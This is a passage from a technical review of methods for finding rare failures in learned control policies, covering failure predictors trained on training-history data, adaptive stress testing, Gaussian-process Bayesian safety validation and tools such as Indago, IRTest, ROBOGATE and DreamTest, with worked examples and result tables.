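Including the training stage as an input lets the network learn that a failure late in training is stronger evidence about the finished policy than an early one. Not every later method keeps this input. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, train a classifier on configurations and their outcomes, and report finding 50% more failures than earlier techniques.

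### Why the ranking is enough

The network still has a difficult extrapolation to make. Towards the end of training there are few failures, so it has little basis for judging whether a dangerous configuration now fails once in 100 episodes or once in 10,000. For a search, however, this doesn't matter. Uesato and colleagues explain why with an idealised case in which the failure probability is a product of two factors:

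$$q(c,t) = g(c)\,h(t).$$

Here $g(c)$ describes how difficult the configuration is, and $h(t)$ describes how fragile the policy is at stage $t$. Training reduces $h$ but does not change $g$, so the finished policy fails much less often than earlier versions, but the same configurations remain the most dangerous. A predictor that has learned the shape of $g$ therefore ranks configurations correctly even if its estimate of $h$ is off by a factor of 100.

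Suppose one starting pose in 1,000 is hard, with $g = 0.5$, and all other poses have $g = 0.0005$. Let $h$ be 1 for a version saved late in training and 0.01 for the finished policy.

| Starting pose | Share of poses | Falls, late-training version | Falls, finished policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 200 |
| Other | the rest | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| All | | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

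In 100,000 episodes, the late-training version starts from a hard pose about 100 times and falls in about 50 of those. It also falls about 50 times in the other 99,900 episodes. A classifier can easily learn to distinguish hard poses from the rest with this data, whereas the same number of episodes with the finished policy would produce only about one fall. If the classifier estimates the finished policy's chance of falling from a hard pose at 20% when it is really 0.5%, the hard poses still rank highest, so the search runs the same episodes it would have run with perfect estimates.

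To estimate the failure probability, Uesato and colleagues use the predictor only to choose episodes for importance sampling, and they count failures in real runs. If they averaged the predictor's output instead, the estimate would depend on the scale of that output.

### Running the highest-scoring configuration

If the tester knew the true $q$, the best strategy would be to find the configuration with the highest failure probability and run it again and again until an episode failed. Uesato and colleagues prove that no other strategy has a lower expected number of episodes. But the tester has only the estimate $\hat q$, and their search algorithm is more cautious:

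1. Draw $n$ configurations from the operating distribution.
2. Score each of them with the predictor, without running the policy.
3. Run the policy on the configuration with the highest score.
4. Stop if the episode fails. Otherwise, return to the first step with a new set of configurations.

This caution is needed because the predictor makes mistakes, and its highest score may well be one of them. An optimiser that searches the whole configuration space for the maximum of $\hat q$ tends to find the points where the predictor most overestimates the danger. If the finished policy always passes at such a point, running it there repeatedly will never produce a failure. If the search draws new candidates each time, one mistake wastes only one episode. In the humanoid example, if training had eliminated failures from half of the hard poses but the predictor still ranked all of them at the top,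 the search would take about twice as long but still succeed. Drawing candidates from the operating distribution also keeps them realistic, whereas an unrestricted optimiser could select configurations outside the predictor's training data.

The number of candidates, $n$, determines how much the search relies on the predictor. With $n = 1$, the search is plain Monte Carlo, and as $n$ grows, it gets closer to choosing the predictor's global maximum. In the humanoid example, with a predictor that ranks poses perfectly, the average number of episodes before the first fall depends on $n$ as follows.

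| Candidates per episode | Chance that they include a hard pose | Average episodes to the first fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 100 | 10% | 2,100 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 320 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 200 |

Using more than 10,000 candidates gains nothing here, because every episode already starts from a hard pose. Uesato and colleagues used 1,000 or 10,000, depending on the task. Scoring that many takes little compute compared with running an episode, because a small network can evaluate thousands of configurations at once.

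### Results on driving and humanoid policies

Uesato and colleagues tested the search on five driving policies and five humanoid policies. They compared it with plain Monte Carlo and with a baseline that uses the same training record without learning from it. The baseline replays configurations on which the policy failed during training, to see whether the finished policy still fails on them. The table gives the number of episodes to a first failure for the easiest, median and hardest of the five policies.

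| Task and method | Fewest episodes | Median | Most episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, plain Monte Carlo | 200 | 1,000 | 2,700 |
| Driving, predictor | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Humanoid, plain Monte Carlo | 60,000 | 110,000 | 180,000 |
| Humanoid, replay of old failures | 9,000 | 10,000 | none found for one policy |
| Humanoid, predictor | 19 | 33 | 56 |

At the median, the predictor reduces the number of episodes by a factor of 200 for driving and about 3,300 for the humanoid. The saving in time is smaller, because the tester also has to train the predictor. When Uesato and colleagues checked 50 humanoid policies, each episode took about 2.5 seconds of processor time. At that speed, the 110,000 episodes of standard evaluation would take a little over three days on one processor. The 10,000 episodes used to train the predictor would take seven hours and the 33 episodes of the guided search less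 than a minute and a half, so almost all the time in a predictor-guided search of the humanoid goes into training. Uesato and colleagues include training in their timings, and report that their methods take minutes to hours where standard evaluation takes days.

At the median, replaying old failures led to a new one about eleven times as fast as trying random configurations, so the finished humanoid policies share some weaknesses with their predecessors. But the predictor was about 300 times faster than replay, so most of the gain must come from generalising across the recorded failures. One recorded fall is weak evidence that a pose is dangerous, since it may have been bad luck or a fault that training has since removed. A predictor trained on thousands of episodes can learn what the dangerous poses have in common, and a search can then use it to look for more extreme examples than any in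 the record. That search can also continue after a list of old failures would have run out.

The humanoid figures also show that the product $g(c)h(t)$ can only be an approximation. The poses the search selected made the finished policies fall about 3,300 times as often as an average pose did. If failure probabilities had kept the same proportions throughout training, a weaker version that fell once in 1,000 episodes would have fallen from those poses with probability 3.3, which is impossible. So the proportions must have changed as the policy improved. The search works as long as the most dangerous poses stay near the top of the ranking, which does not require an exact product.

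Two choices in the experiments affect how strong this evidence is. Uesato and colleagues used the predictor to select the best version of each humanoid policy, and then searched that version for failures. This probably made the test harder, because a version that scores well on the predictor is more likely to have weaknesses that the predictor misses. The driving policies, however, had trained on harder tracks than those in the test. Harder tracks cause more crashes, so the predictor may have had more failures to learn from than ordinary training would provide.

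The number of episodes to a first failure is also a poor measure of coverage, because repeating the search tends to find more falls of the kind the predictor ranks highest.

### Choosing among 50 policies

A developer who has saved many versions of a policy wants to deploy the most reliable one. Uesato and colleagues posed this problem using the 50 humanoid versions from the later part of training. In a plain Monte Carlo test much shorter than the full 231-day check, 36 of the 50 never fell. Such a test gives the developer no basis for choosing among those 36.

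A policy that falls once in 10,000 episodes has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without a fall, and one that is ten times as reliable has a 99% chance, so both usually get a perfect score. If the tester could choose poses that cause falls 3,000 times as often as average poses, the weaker policy would fall about 300 times in 1,000 episodes and the stronger one about 30 times.

Comparing the raw counts would be unfair, because the predictor may be more accurate for one version than for another. Uesato and colleagues therefore compared estimated failure probabilities, using importance sampling to correct for how the episodes were selected. Selecting episodes with the predictor let them rank versions that had tied under plain testing. Ranking versions may be the most practical use of the method, since developers have to choose one after every round of training.

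### What the method assumes

The method assumes that earlier agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues write that the continuation approach "learns failure modes in related but less robust agents". Reliability doesn't have to improve steadily, because in the idealised product, changes in the humanoid policies' reliability affect only $h$, not the ranking.

A change in the ranking would hurt the search more. Suppose training eliminated all falls from the hard poses in the earlier example, and the finished policy now fell only from the others, at the old rate of once in 200,000 episodes. With 10,000 candidates per episode, the search would start nearly every episode from a pose that was no longer dangerous. It would almost never find a fall, and would find far fewer than plain Monte Carlo. The tester would see only a long series of passes, just as with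 a very safe policy.

Training might well have this effect, since it most strongly corrects the most frequent failures. The record would also lack any failure caused by a habit the policy learned late. The ten policies in the study are evidence that the assumption can hold. Xu and colleagues later found further support when re-running logged configurations on three finished policies changed only 2% to 10% of the outcomes, though that figure counts passes as well as failures.

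### Does a yes-or-no signal also defeat AST?

Uesato and colleagues argue that the cross-entropy method, an established way to search for dangerous episodes without any record of the policy's training, can't get started when the only signal is whether an episode failed. Their argument could also apply to other methods that learn from the finished policy, including adaptive stress testing.

The cross-entropy method works in rounds. In each round, it draws episodes from a proposal distribution, selects the most dangerous few per cent and shifts the proposal towards them. Early rounds contain no failures, so the method selects the episodes that came closest to failing, and the threshold for selection becomes stricter as the proposal moves. With a yes-or-no signal, all the passes in the first round have the same score, so there is no basis for selecting among them or shifting the proposal. With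 5,000 episodes per round and a policy that fails once in 110,000, the chance that a round contains even one failure is about 4%.

A graded score removes the obstacle, even for learned policies. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the cross-entropy method to two finished driving policies, one of them a neural network that steers from camera images, without needing failures from earlier versions. Each episode was scored by its shortest time to collision, and each round kept the worst 1%. For the camera-based policy, 20 rounds of 1,000 episodes were enough to learn a proposal that produced up to 18 times as many dangerous episodes as plain Monte Carlo.

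So the argument is about the signal, not the policy. A graded score would have been easy to define in Uesato and colleagues' two tasks. Xu and colleagues sorted failures on similar tasks by the height of the humanoid's torso and the car's distance from the centre of the road. The lowest torso height in an episode could serve as a miss distance, although a robot that dips and recovers isn't necessarily close to falling. Nobody has shown how many episodes a search with such a score would have needed, because Uesato and colleagues compared their method only with plain Monte Carlo and replay.

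A graded score is also not always better than a pass-or-fail label once there are enough failures to learn from. Xu and colleagues trained two simple surrogates on the same records, one to predict pass or fail and the other to predict a continuous measure of severity. The pass-or-fail surrogate ranked failures better on all three tasks, although the margin was small on two. The continuation approach adds failures from weaker versions of the policy, which makes the pass-or-fail signal informative enough that the tester may not need a miss distance.

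The argument doesn't usually apply to AST, because the reward for a safe episode includes the miss distance, so the adversary can start improving from the first episode. Moss and colleagues compared AST with the cross-entropy method on flight-planning software, giving both methods a miss distance and 5,000 episodes.

| Method | Failures in 5,000 episodes | First failure at episode |
|---|---|---|
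| Plain Monte Carlo | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| AST with tree search | 4,394 | 61 |

AST did far better overall, but the gap in failure counts overstates its advantage at finding different faults. After finding a failure, the search kept returning to it to make it more likely, and Moss and colleagues note that some of the failures differ only slightly. Time to first failure is a better measure of early performance, and AST reached its first failure about twice as fast as plain Monte Carlo in this single comparison. Moss and colleagues also found that miss distance was a noisy measure of how close an episode was to failing. For roughly the first 500 episodes, their tree search behaved much like random sampling.

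Without a miss distance, AST faces much the same problem as the cross-entropy method. Lee and colleagues suggest giving every safe episode the same large penalty in that case, but this penalty does not distinguish near misses from wide ones. The adversary's only other signal is the reward for likely disturbances. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that this reward may lead the adversary away from failures, since a mature system fails only after a series of unlikely events.

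Koren and Kochenderfer tested this at the pedestrian crossing with deep reinforcement learning, tree search, and Go-Explore, an algorithm built for video games in which rewards are extremely rare. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to a promising one by replaying the disturbances that led there, and explores at random from that point.

| Scenario | Miss distance | Pedestrian's start | Steps | Deep learning | Tree search | Go-Explore |
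|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | 4 m | 50 | collision | collision | collision |
| Medium | no | 6 m | 50 | none | collision | collision |
| Hard | no | 6 m | 100 | none | none | collision |

The deep-learning adversary, which found the most likely collisions in the easy scenario, found none without a miss distance. The comparison isn't clean because the pedestrian also started further away in the medium scenario. In the easy one, average disturbances were enough to cause a collision, so it would probably have been solvable even without a miss distance. The step from medium to hard is more informative because it only divides the same five seconds into twice as many decisions, and this was enough to make tree search fail.

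Go-Explore succeeded because it explores systematically, and uniform sampling also helped. In this study, both Go-Explore and tree search drew random disturbances uniformly from the allowed range, so extreme values came up much more often than they would in operation. A collision that is very rare under the disturbance model may be common enough under uniform sampling for a search to find it without guidance. The driver was also a hand-written model, so the experiment doesn't show how often unguided exploration would succeed against a trained network that fails only in a few narrow situations.

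Uesato and colleagues' argument therefore counts against AST when no useful miss distance is available, and it applies most strongly to adversaries that learn by small improvements. A record of earlier failures could help there as well. A tester could train the adversary against a weak version of the policy, which fails often, and then continue training it against stronger versions, ending with the finished one. This would apply the continuation approach to disturbances instead of configurations, and it would also assume that the weak version and the finished policy fail in related ways.

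## Surrogates fitted to the finished policy while it is tested

A record of training failures helps only if the finished policy still fails in similar situations, and many testers have no such record. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, tested a robot-arm policy that had learned by copying demonstrations. Demonstrations are typically successes, so they contain little information about failure, and developers often don't release them.

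The alternative is to learn from the finished policy alone, in a loop:

1. Run the policy at a few configurations and record the outcomes.
2. Fit a surrogate that gives both a prediction and a measure of its own uncertainty for every untested configuration.
3. Use the prediction and the uncertainty to choose the next configuration, and run the policy there.
4. Refit the surrogate and return to the third step until the budget runs out.

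The uncertainty matters because the surrogate starts with almost no data. A low predicted risk could mean that the policy passed several nearby tests or that nobody has tested there yet, and the search should treat the two cases differently.

### Gaussian processes

The usual surrogate for this loop is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. It treats the values of the unknown function at any set of configurations as jointly normal. The kernel, $k(c,c')$, sets the correlation between the values at configurations $c$ and $c'$, which usually fades as they get farther apart. Running the policy gives the value at one configuration, and the rules of conditional probability update the predictions everywhere else.

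If the average is zero before any runs, the updated prediction $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ at a new configuration $c$ are

$$\mu(c) = \mathbf{k}(c)^\top K^{-1} \mathbf{z}, \qquad \sigma^2(c) = k(c,c) - \mathbf{k}(c)^\top K^{-1}\, \mathbf{k}(c).$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ lists the recorded outcomes, $K$ holds the kernel values between every pair of tested configurations, and $\mathbf{k}(c)$ holds the kernel values between $c$ and each tested configuration. The prediction is therefore a weighted sum of past outcomes. The outcomes do not appear in the second formula, so for a given kernel the uncertainty depends only on which configurations the tester has tried.

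The kernel is an assumption about how smoothly the policy's behaviour changes. Liao and colleagues use a smooth kernel proportional to $e^{-(r/\ell)^2}$, where $r$ is the distance between two configurations and $\ell$ is the length scale, the distance over which the correlation fades. They fit a separate length scale for each setting, such as table height or camera position. In their 2023 method, Bayesian safety validation, Moss and colleagues use a rougher kernel proportional to $e^{-r/\ell}$ because it allows more variation between nearby configurations.

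Both formulas assume real-valued outcomes. The surrogate in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) predicts such a value, a score that crosses a threshold when the system fails. If each test instead records a pass as 0 and a failure as 1, a Gaussian process fitted to those numbers could predict a failure probability of 1.3 or −0.2. Moss and colleagues avoid this by fitting the process to the logit, $\log\frac{y}{1-y}$, which maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. Since the logit of exactly 0 or 1 is infinite, they first replace 0 with $\varepsilon$ and 1 with $1-\varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a failure becomes 4.6 and a pass −4.6. The inverse transformation turns each prediction back into a probability, $\hat q(c)$.

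Suppose the tester has run the policy once and it passed. The table shows the surrogate's predictions at various distances from that run, with uncertainty as a share of its starting value.

| Distance, in length scales | Predicted failure probability, rough kernel | Uncertainty left, rough kernel | Uncertainty left, smooth kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 43% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 80% | 63% |
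| 1 | 15% | 93% | 93% |
| 3 | 44% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Far from any run, the predicted failure probability returns to 50%, its value with no data. That is far too pessimistic for a good policy, but it keeps the search from treating untested configurations as safe. Close to a run, the smooth kernel reduces uncertainty much more than the rough kernel does. It therefore needs fewer runs to map a policy whose behaviour changes gradually, but it may predict success with little uncertainty between two passing runs where the policy fails in a narrow region. Neural networks can have such failures, so the rough kernel is the safer choice.

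Fitting the length scale to the data does not solve this problem when failures are rare. If every run so far has passed, the outcomes are constant, and the best fit is a very long length scale. The surrogate's predictions would then have the least uncertainty while the tester still knows very little about where the policy fails.

Moss and colleagues' formulas also have no noise term, so the surrogate reproduces every recorded outcome exactly. This suits a system that always gives the same result from the same configuration. But a humanoid that falls once in 200 runs when started from a certain pose will probably pass the first time the search tries that pose, and the surrogate will then classify the pose as safe. Liao and colleagues include a noise term, so a single outcome has less influence on the surrogate's prediction.

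### Three rules for choosing the next run

Bayesian safety validation chooses three configurations per round, each by a different rule, then runs the system on all three and refits the surrogate. The first rule explores. In round $t$, it selects

$$c_1 = \arg\max_c \; \sigma(c)\, p(c)^{1/(\alpha t)},$$

where $p(c)$ is the likelihood of the configuration in operation and $\alpha$ is a constant. The exponent makes likelihood matter less over time. With $\alpha = 1$, a configuration that is 1,000 times as likely as another gets 1,000 times the weight in the first round, twice the weight in the tenth and only 7% more in the hundredth. The search therefore covers common situations first and the rest of the space later.

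The second rule refines the boundary between passing and failing configurations:

$$c_2 = \arg\max_c \; \big[\hat q(c)\,(1-\hat q(c)) + \lambda\,\sigma(c)\big]\, p(c)^{1/(\alpha t)}.$$

The product $\hat q(1-\hat q)$ is largest where the predicted failure probability is one half, which is the surrogate's estimated boundary of the failure region. The constant $\lambda$, which Moss and colleagues set to 0.1, adds a little weight for uncertainty. Runs at the boundary show how large a failure region is, whereas another run in the middle of a known region would add almost no information.

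The third rule draws a configuration at random from the predicted failure region, in proportion to its likelihood in operation:

$$c_3 \sim p(c)\,\mathbb{1}\{\hat q(c) + \lambda\,\sigma(c) \ge 0.5\}.$$

This rule finds the failures that matter most in practice. It also approximates the ideal proposal distribution for importance sampling, which would draw only failures, in proportion to how often each occurs in operation.

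Moss and colleagues tested the rules separately and together on a problem with two square failure regions, one less likely than the other. Each version had 90 runs. The last column compares the surrogate's estimate of the failure probability with the true value.

| Rules used | Runs that failed | Likelihood of the most likely failure found | Error in the estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
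| Exploration only | 4% | 0.0003 | 4% |
| Boundary only | 41% | 0.0003 | 94% |
| Failure region only | 71% | 0.0019 | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 0.0024 | 4% |

Used alone, the boundary rule tends to trace the edge of one failure region and miss the other, which explains its huge error. Sampling the failure region finds the most failures but also samples too little of the rest of the space. A tester who judged these searches by the number of failures would choose this rule alone and get a probability estimate that is off by a fifth. Exploration alone estimates the probability about as well as all three rules together, so the other two mainly contribute more failures and likelier ones.

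### Test problems and a runway detector

Moss and colleagues compared their method with simpler designs on three test problems whose true failure probability they could calculate. Each problem has two settings. The simpler designs, such as a regular grid and uniform random sampling, don't use outcomes to choose runs. Every design had about 1,000 runs and used the same kind of Gaussian process.

| Shape of the failures | Share of the space that fails | Share of the method's runs that failed | Error, best simpler design | Error, Bayesian safety validation |
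|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large region | about a third | 59% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Two squares | about 5% | 48% | 17% | 0.7% |
| Three smooth regions | about 5% | 46% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Plain Monte Carlo did much worse. With a budget of 252,500 runs, it produced no estimate on the first problem, whereas Bayesian safety validation settled on an accurate one after roughly 100. The failures in this problem fill a third of the space, but the operating distribution almost never reaches that part. Bayesian safety validation is free to search anywhere, so it finds them at once. Failures that occupy a tiny part of the space would be much harder for it to find.

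The main case study is a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's front camera. The network is one component of a landing system, not a complete control policy, so each run is a single simulated image instead of an episode. A run fails if the network misses the runway. The search varies two settings, the angle of descent (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles). In operation the angle is usually close to 3 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the search could test approaches that pilots would not normally fly.

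The search found 571 failures in 999 runs, in several separate regions. It estimated the failure probability at 0.58%, and the estimate settled after just over 400 runs. At that rate, plain Monte Carlo would find about six failures in 999 runs and would need some 17,000 runs to measure the probability to within 10%. But nobody knows the true probability for this network, so the error of the estimate is unknown. Many of the 571 failures are close together, so an engineer would learn more from the map of the failure regions than from the count.

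Moss and colleagues report that the method was being used alongside established aviation software procedures to help certify an autonomous cargo aircraft's learned components with the Federal Aviation Administration. They also warn that the most likely failure and the failure probability depend heavily on the operating distribution the tester supplies.

The method can also handle randomness during an episode, at least in a small problem. In one test, a simulated agent had to work out its position and then stop near a target, and it failed if it never stopped. The search could vary only the agent's starting position. The agent failed in 9% of the runs the search chose, compared with about 0.04% of ordinary runs.

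There is less evidence on complete learned policies. *基于贝叶斯优化的机载智能避让系统安全性评估*, a Chinese journal article, applies a similar search to an aircraft avoidance system that includes a module trained by reinforcement learning. It reports more detailed failure boundaries and more precise probability estimates than uniform sampling or plain Monte Carlo gave with few runs.

Liao and colleagues tested their robot-arm policy on real hardware, varying the object's position, the table height and the camera viewpoint. They first ran the policy in all 2,331 feasible configurations of three tasks, at about a minute each, and then used the results to simulate searches with a budget of 100 runs. Each search began with 30 random runs and chose the rest to reduce uncertainty. It typically needed 60 to 80 runs to predict the policy's performance across all configurations as well as 100 random runs did. This gain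 is smaller than those in the test problems, partly because they wanted to map performance everywhere rather than concentrate on failures. A group of separately trained neural networks, whose disagreement measured uncertainty, worked better as the surrogate than a Gaussian process.

### Many runs and many settings

Refitting a Gaussian process requires inverting the matrix $K$, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of runs. Refitting after 10,000 runs therefore takes 1,000 times as long as after 1,000. At 100,000 runs, the matrix has 10 billion entries and takes up about 80 gigabytes. The method suits slow simulators and real hardware, where a tester can do only a few hundred or a few thousand runs anyway.

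The number of settings is a tighter limit. Every problem in Moss and colleagues' study has two settings, except the one with an agent that had to stop near a target. They estimate the failure probability on a grid of 500 by 500 points, and a grid that fine in eight dimensions would have about $4 \times 10^{21}$ points. Exploration also becomes harder, because a failure region that spans half the range of every setting fills a quarter of a two-dimensional space but only 0.4% of an eight-dimensional one.

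In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that a search based on Gaussian processes degraded on driving scenarios described by 384 numbers. They attribute this to the number of runs, 170, but fitting a Gaussian process to 170 runs only requires inverting a 170-by-170 matrix, which a computer can do almost instantly. The 384 dimensions are a more plausible cause.

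In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a simpler scheme to handle eight settings of a robot that picks up and places objects, including friction, the object's mass and the number of obstacles. Kim first spreads 10,000 episodes evenly over the space of settings for each of two robot arms. For one of the arms, Kim then divides the range of each continuous setting into ten bins, keeps the bins with a success rate between 30% and 70%, and runs another 10,000 episodes within them. All the testing took less than 14 hours on one graphics card.

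The surrogate is a logistic regression, which gives each setting a weight and adds up the risks. It is less flexible than a Gaussian process but easy to read. For example, a version with only friction and mass gives a formula for the friction at which half the attempts succeed:

$$\text{friction} = \frac{1.469 + 0.419\,m}{3.691 - 1.400\,m},$$

where $m$ is the mass in kilograms. The formula gives 0.43 for an object of 0.1 kg and 0.82 for one of 1 kg, although Kim's text puts the second figure at 0.62.

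Adding the second stage raised the surrogate's AUC from 0.754 to 0.780. The AUC is the chance that the surrogate assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The improvement is small, and the second stage also doubled the data. Kim reports the same AUC of 0.754 for 20,000 evenly spread runs as for the first 10,000, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from choosing runs near the boundary.

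ROBOGATE is also weak evidence about rare failures of learned policies. The controller in these 30,000 runs was a hand-written script, and it failed in two thirds of the first-stage runs on the arm that Kim studied further. Kim did not use this sampling on the study's seven learned policies, but ran them on 68 fixed scenarios in the same simulator. All seven failed every scenario, although one succeeded in about 98% of attempts on a benchmark in a different simulator. If a policy failed once in 100,000 episodes, 10,000 evenly spread runs would probably contain no failures, and the success rate in every bin would stay far above 70%. Kim's algorithm would then fall back on ranges chosen from domain knowledge, so the second stage would no longer adapt to the policy.

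### Correcting a surrogate from another agent

A tester can also start with a surrogate trained on a different agent and correct it during the test. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of this kind called IRTest. Its initial surrogate is a neural network trained on up to a million labelled cases from another version of the agent or from an agent controlled by a different algorithm.

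One time in five, IRTest runs a case drawn from the operating distribution. Otherwise, it keeps drawing cases until the surrogate gives one a score above 0.5, then runs that case. After every 5,000 runs, it trains the surrogate further on the outcomes so far. Yang and colleagues tested three agents this way, with 150,000 runs each, far more than a Gaussian process could handle.

| Task | Numbers describing a case | Average precision, before and after | Flagged cases that fail | Failures that the surrogate flags |
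|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three predators chase a prey | 60 | 0.08 → 0.16 | 6% → 25% | 56% → 24% |
| Three agents move to landmarks | 60 | 0.12 → 0.59 | 14% → 64% | 37% → 51% |
| Two-legged robot crosses rough ground | 10 | 0.18 → 0.27 | 17% → 35% | 41% → 27% |

Average precision, which summarises how well the surrogate ranks failures above passes, rose in all three tasks. Runs on flagged cases also became two to five times as likely to fail. But in two tasks, the corrected surrogate flagged a smaller share of all failures than the original had.

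The random draws limit this narrowing. Without them, the surrogate learns only from cases it has already flagged, and for the two-legged robot it ended up flagging just 4% of failures. The random draws can also reveal a kind of failure the original agent never had, but no faster than plain Monte Carlo would.

Retraining a whole network takes many runs. For smaller budgets, IRTest combines three existing surrogates and adjusts only the weight of each. After 10,000 runs, the combination reached an average precision of 0.15, 0.54 and 0.22 on the three tasks, compared with 0.10, 0.21 and 0.21 for retraining. But the comparison favors the combination, because one of its three surrogates had been trained on the agent under test. The experiment shows that IRTest can pick out a good surrogate from a small set, but a tester with a new policy may not have a good one to include.

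### The first failure

A surrogate fitted only to the finished policy can't carry over errors from data on older versions of it. In the earlier example, where training had eliminated all falls from the hard poses, a Gaussian process would predict a lower risk of failure there after a few passing tests, and the search would move to other poses. This method would also work for a policy that the tester bought from somebody else without any training record.

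The disadvantage is that nothing guides the search towards failures until it finds one. While every run so far has passed, uncertainty is highest far from the tested configurations. The predicted failure probability is also closest to 50% there, so the boundary rule selects those places, and the third rule counts them as possible failure regions. All three rules therefore mostly spread the runs out. This works well when failures fill 5% of the space, because about 20 well-spread runs will probably include one. If failures fill one part in 100,000, finding one takes roughly 100,000 runs, and the Gaussian process becomes too slow to refit long before then.

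Parashar and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem with a learned grasping policy, where the only signal was success or failure. A version of their search without deliberate exploration did about as well as random testing, because what its surrogate could learn depended on the failures in the initial sample.

The humanoid policies of Uesato and colleagues show how much a training record can help. The median policy fell once in 110,000 episodes, and the history-trained predictor found a fall after 33. If dangerous poses are as rare among all possible poses as they are in operation, a 1,000-run search that starts with no data would have less than a 1% chance of finding a fall to learn from. A graded score would also help, as would a failure found by other means, such as adaptive stress testing, which the tester could add to the surrogate's data before the first round.

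## Do failures seen in training predict those of the finished policy?

A surrogate trained on data from earlier versions of a policy finds failures quickly only if the finished policy fails in situations similar to those where they failed. Adaptive stress testing (AST) doesn't depend on this similarity, because its adversary learns only from the finished policy. The case for AST is therefore stronger the more the kinds of failure change during training.

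### Why hard situations might stay hard, and why they might not

Some situations are hard whatever the policy does. A car that starts facing away from its parking space needs a longer manoeuvre, and a robot that starts off balance has less time to recover. The physics stays the same throughout training, so the same situations could remain the hard ones even as the failure rate falls. Biagiola and Tonella rely on this when they call training failures "representative" of critical configurations for the finished agent. They also expect failures in situations similar to those where earlier versions failed. For example, a car that has learned to park from one difficult position and heading may still fail from the same position if it faces the other way.

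The opposing argument is that training corrects the failures it encounters, because a crash lowers the policy's reward and the next update makes that crash less likely. The failures that remain may be ones that training rarely encountered. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, object on these grounds that a search built on training data is limited in its ability to find new and different crashes. Consistent with this, one of the five humanoid policies that Uesato and colleagues tested did not fall from any pose that had made its predecessors fall, but still fell from others.

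Further training can correct many of the failures a search finds. Biagiola and Tonella resumed training on all the failures their searches had found, and the policies learned to handle every one. Pang and colleagues repaired a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks using examples of their crashes, and a second 12-hour search found 29 crashes where the first had found 139. The count doesn't show whether those 29 were the same kinds of crash as before or new ones. A surrogate trained before the repair would be much more useful if they were the same kinds.

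### Indago and its starting points

Biagiola and Tonella's tool, Indago, searches for configurations that a classifier trained on the log flags as dangerous. They tested it on a car that has to park, a humanoid that has to walk without falling and a car that steers from camera images. They trained each policy until it succeeded in 100 consecutive episodes, and left the earliest episodes out of the classifier's data. The classifiers were weak. In held-out data from the parking log, only 24% of the flagged configurations had failed, and the classifier flagged only 17% of the failures.

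Uesato and colleagues' search draws many configurations and runs the one with the highest score. Indago improves its candidates before running any. Its hill climber makes several altered copies of a configuration, keeps the one with the highest predicted risk and repeats. Its genetic algorithm does this with a whole population and also combines parts of two configurations. Both methods can start from random configurations or recorded failures. Both can also use saliency, the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to each setting, to decide which setting to change and in which direction.

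The table gives the average number of failures among 100 proposed configurations. In the humanoid and driving tasks, where outcomes vary from run to run, a configuration counts as a failure only if the policy failed in more than half of ten runs.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random configurations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sampling, as in Uesato and colleagues | 13 | 1 | 5 |
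| Hill climbing with saliency, random starts | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Genetic algorithm with saliency, random starts | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing with saliency, from recorded failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic algorithm with saliency, from recorded failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Recorded failures, replayed unchanged | 31 | 1 | 13 |

Indago's reported gain of 50% over sampling comes from hill climbing that starts from recorded failures. This search found nine failures per 100 on average, against six for sampling. The genetic algorithm found 24, but its failures were much more alike. Most of the gain in parking and driving comes from the starting points, since neither search found more failures than sampling in either task when started from random points. Replaying the log unchanged, with no surrogate, beat every search in parking and beat hill climbing in driving.

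The humanoid results are better evidence for the surrogate. Replaying old falls found no more failures than trying random poses, but hill climbing found three or four times as many. So the classifier had learned something about dangerous poses that the individual falls did not show.

Biagiola and Tonella then trained policies on easier versions of the tasks, without parked cars for example, so that few recorded failures would recur. Replay found one or two failures per 100 in each task. A hill climber with random starts and a surrogate that predicted a graded score found 3 in parking, 12 for the humanoid and 10 in driving. A pass-or-fail classifier found 3 in each. The graded score probably helped because it lets the surrogate learn from near misses as well as failures, and the parking and driving logs held only 17 and 13 usable failures. These results are good evidence that situations that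 are hard during training stay hard for the finished policy, since a log can point to new failures even when almost none of the old ones recur.

### DreamTest imagines the whole episode

Indago's classifier goes straight from a configuration to a prediction and ignores everything that happened in between. DreamTest, the surrogate that Xu and colleagues developed, also learns from the observations, actions and rewards that the log holds for every step. It trains a world model, a neural network that predicts how a situation will develop, and uses it to imagine an episode from start to finish:

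1. The model converts the configuration into a starting state.
2. It predicts the policy's next action.
3. It updates the state, using that action, the configuration and some randomness.
4. It predicts the chance that the episode ends at this step, and the chance that such an ending is a failure.
5. It returns to the second step until the episode has almost certainly ended or has reached a time limit.

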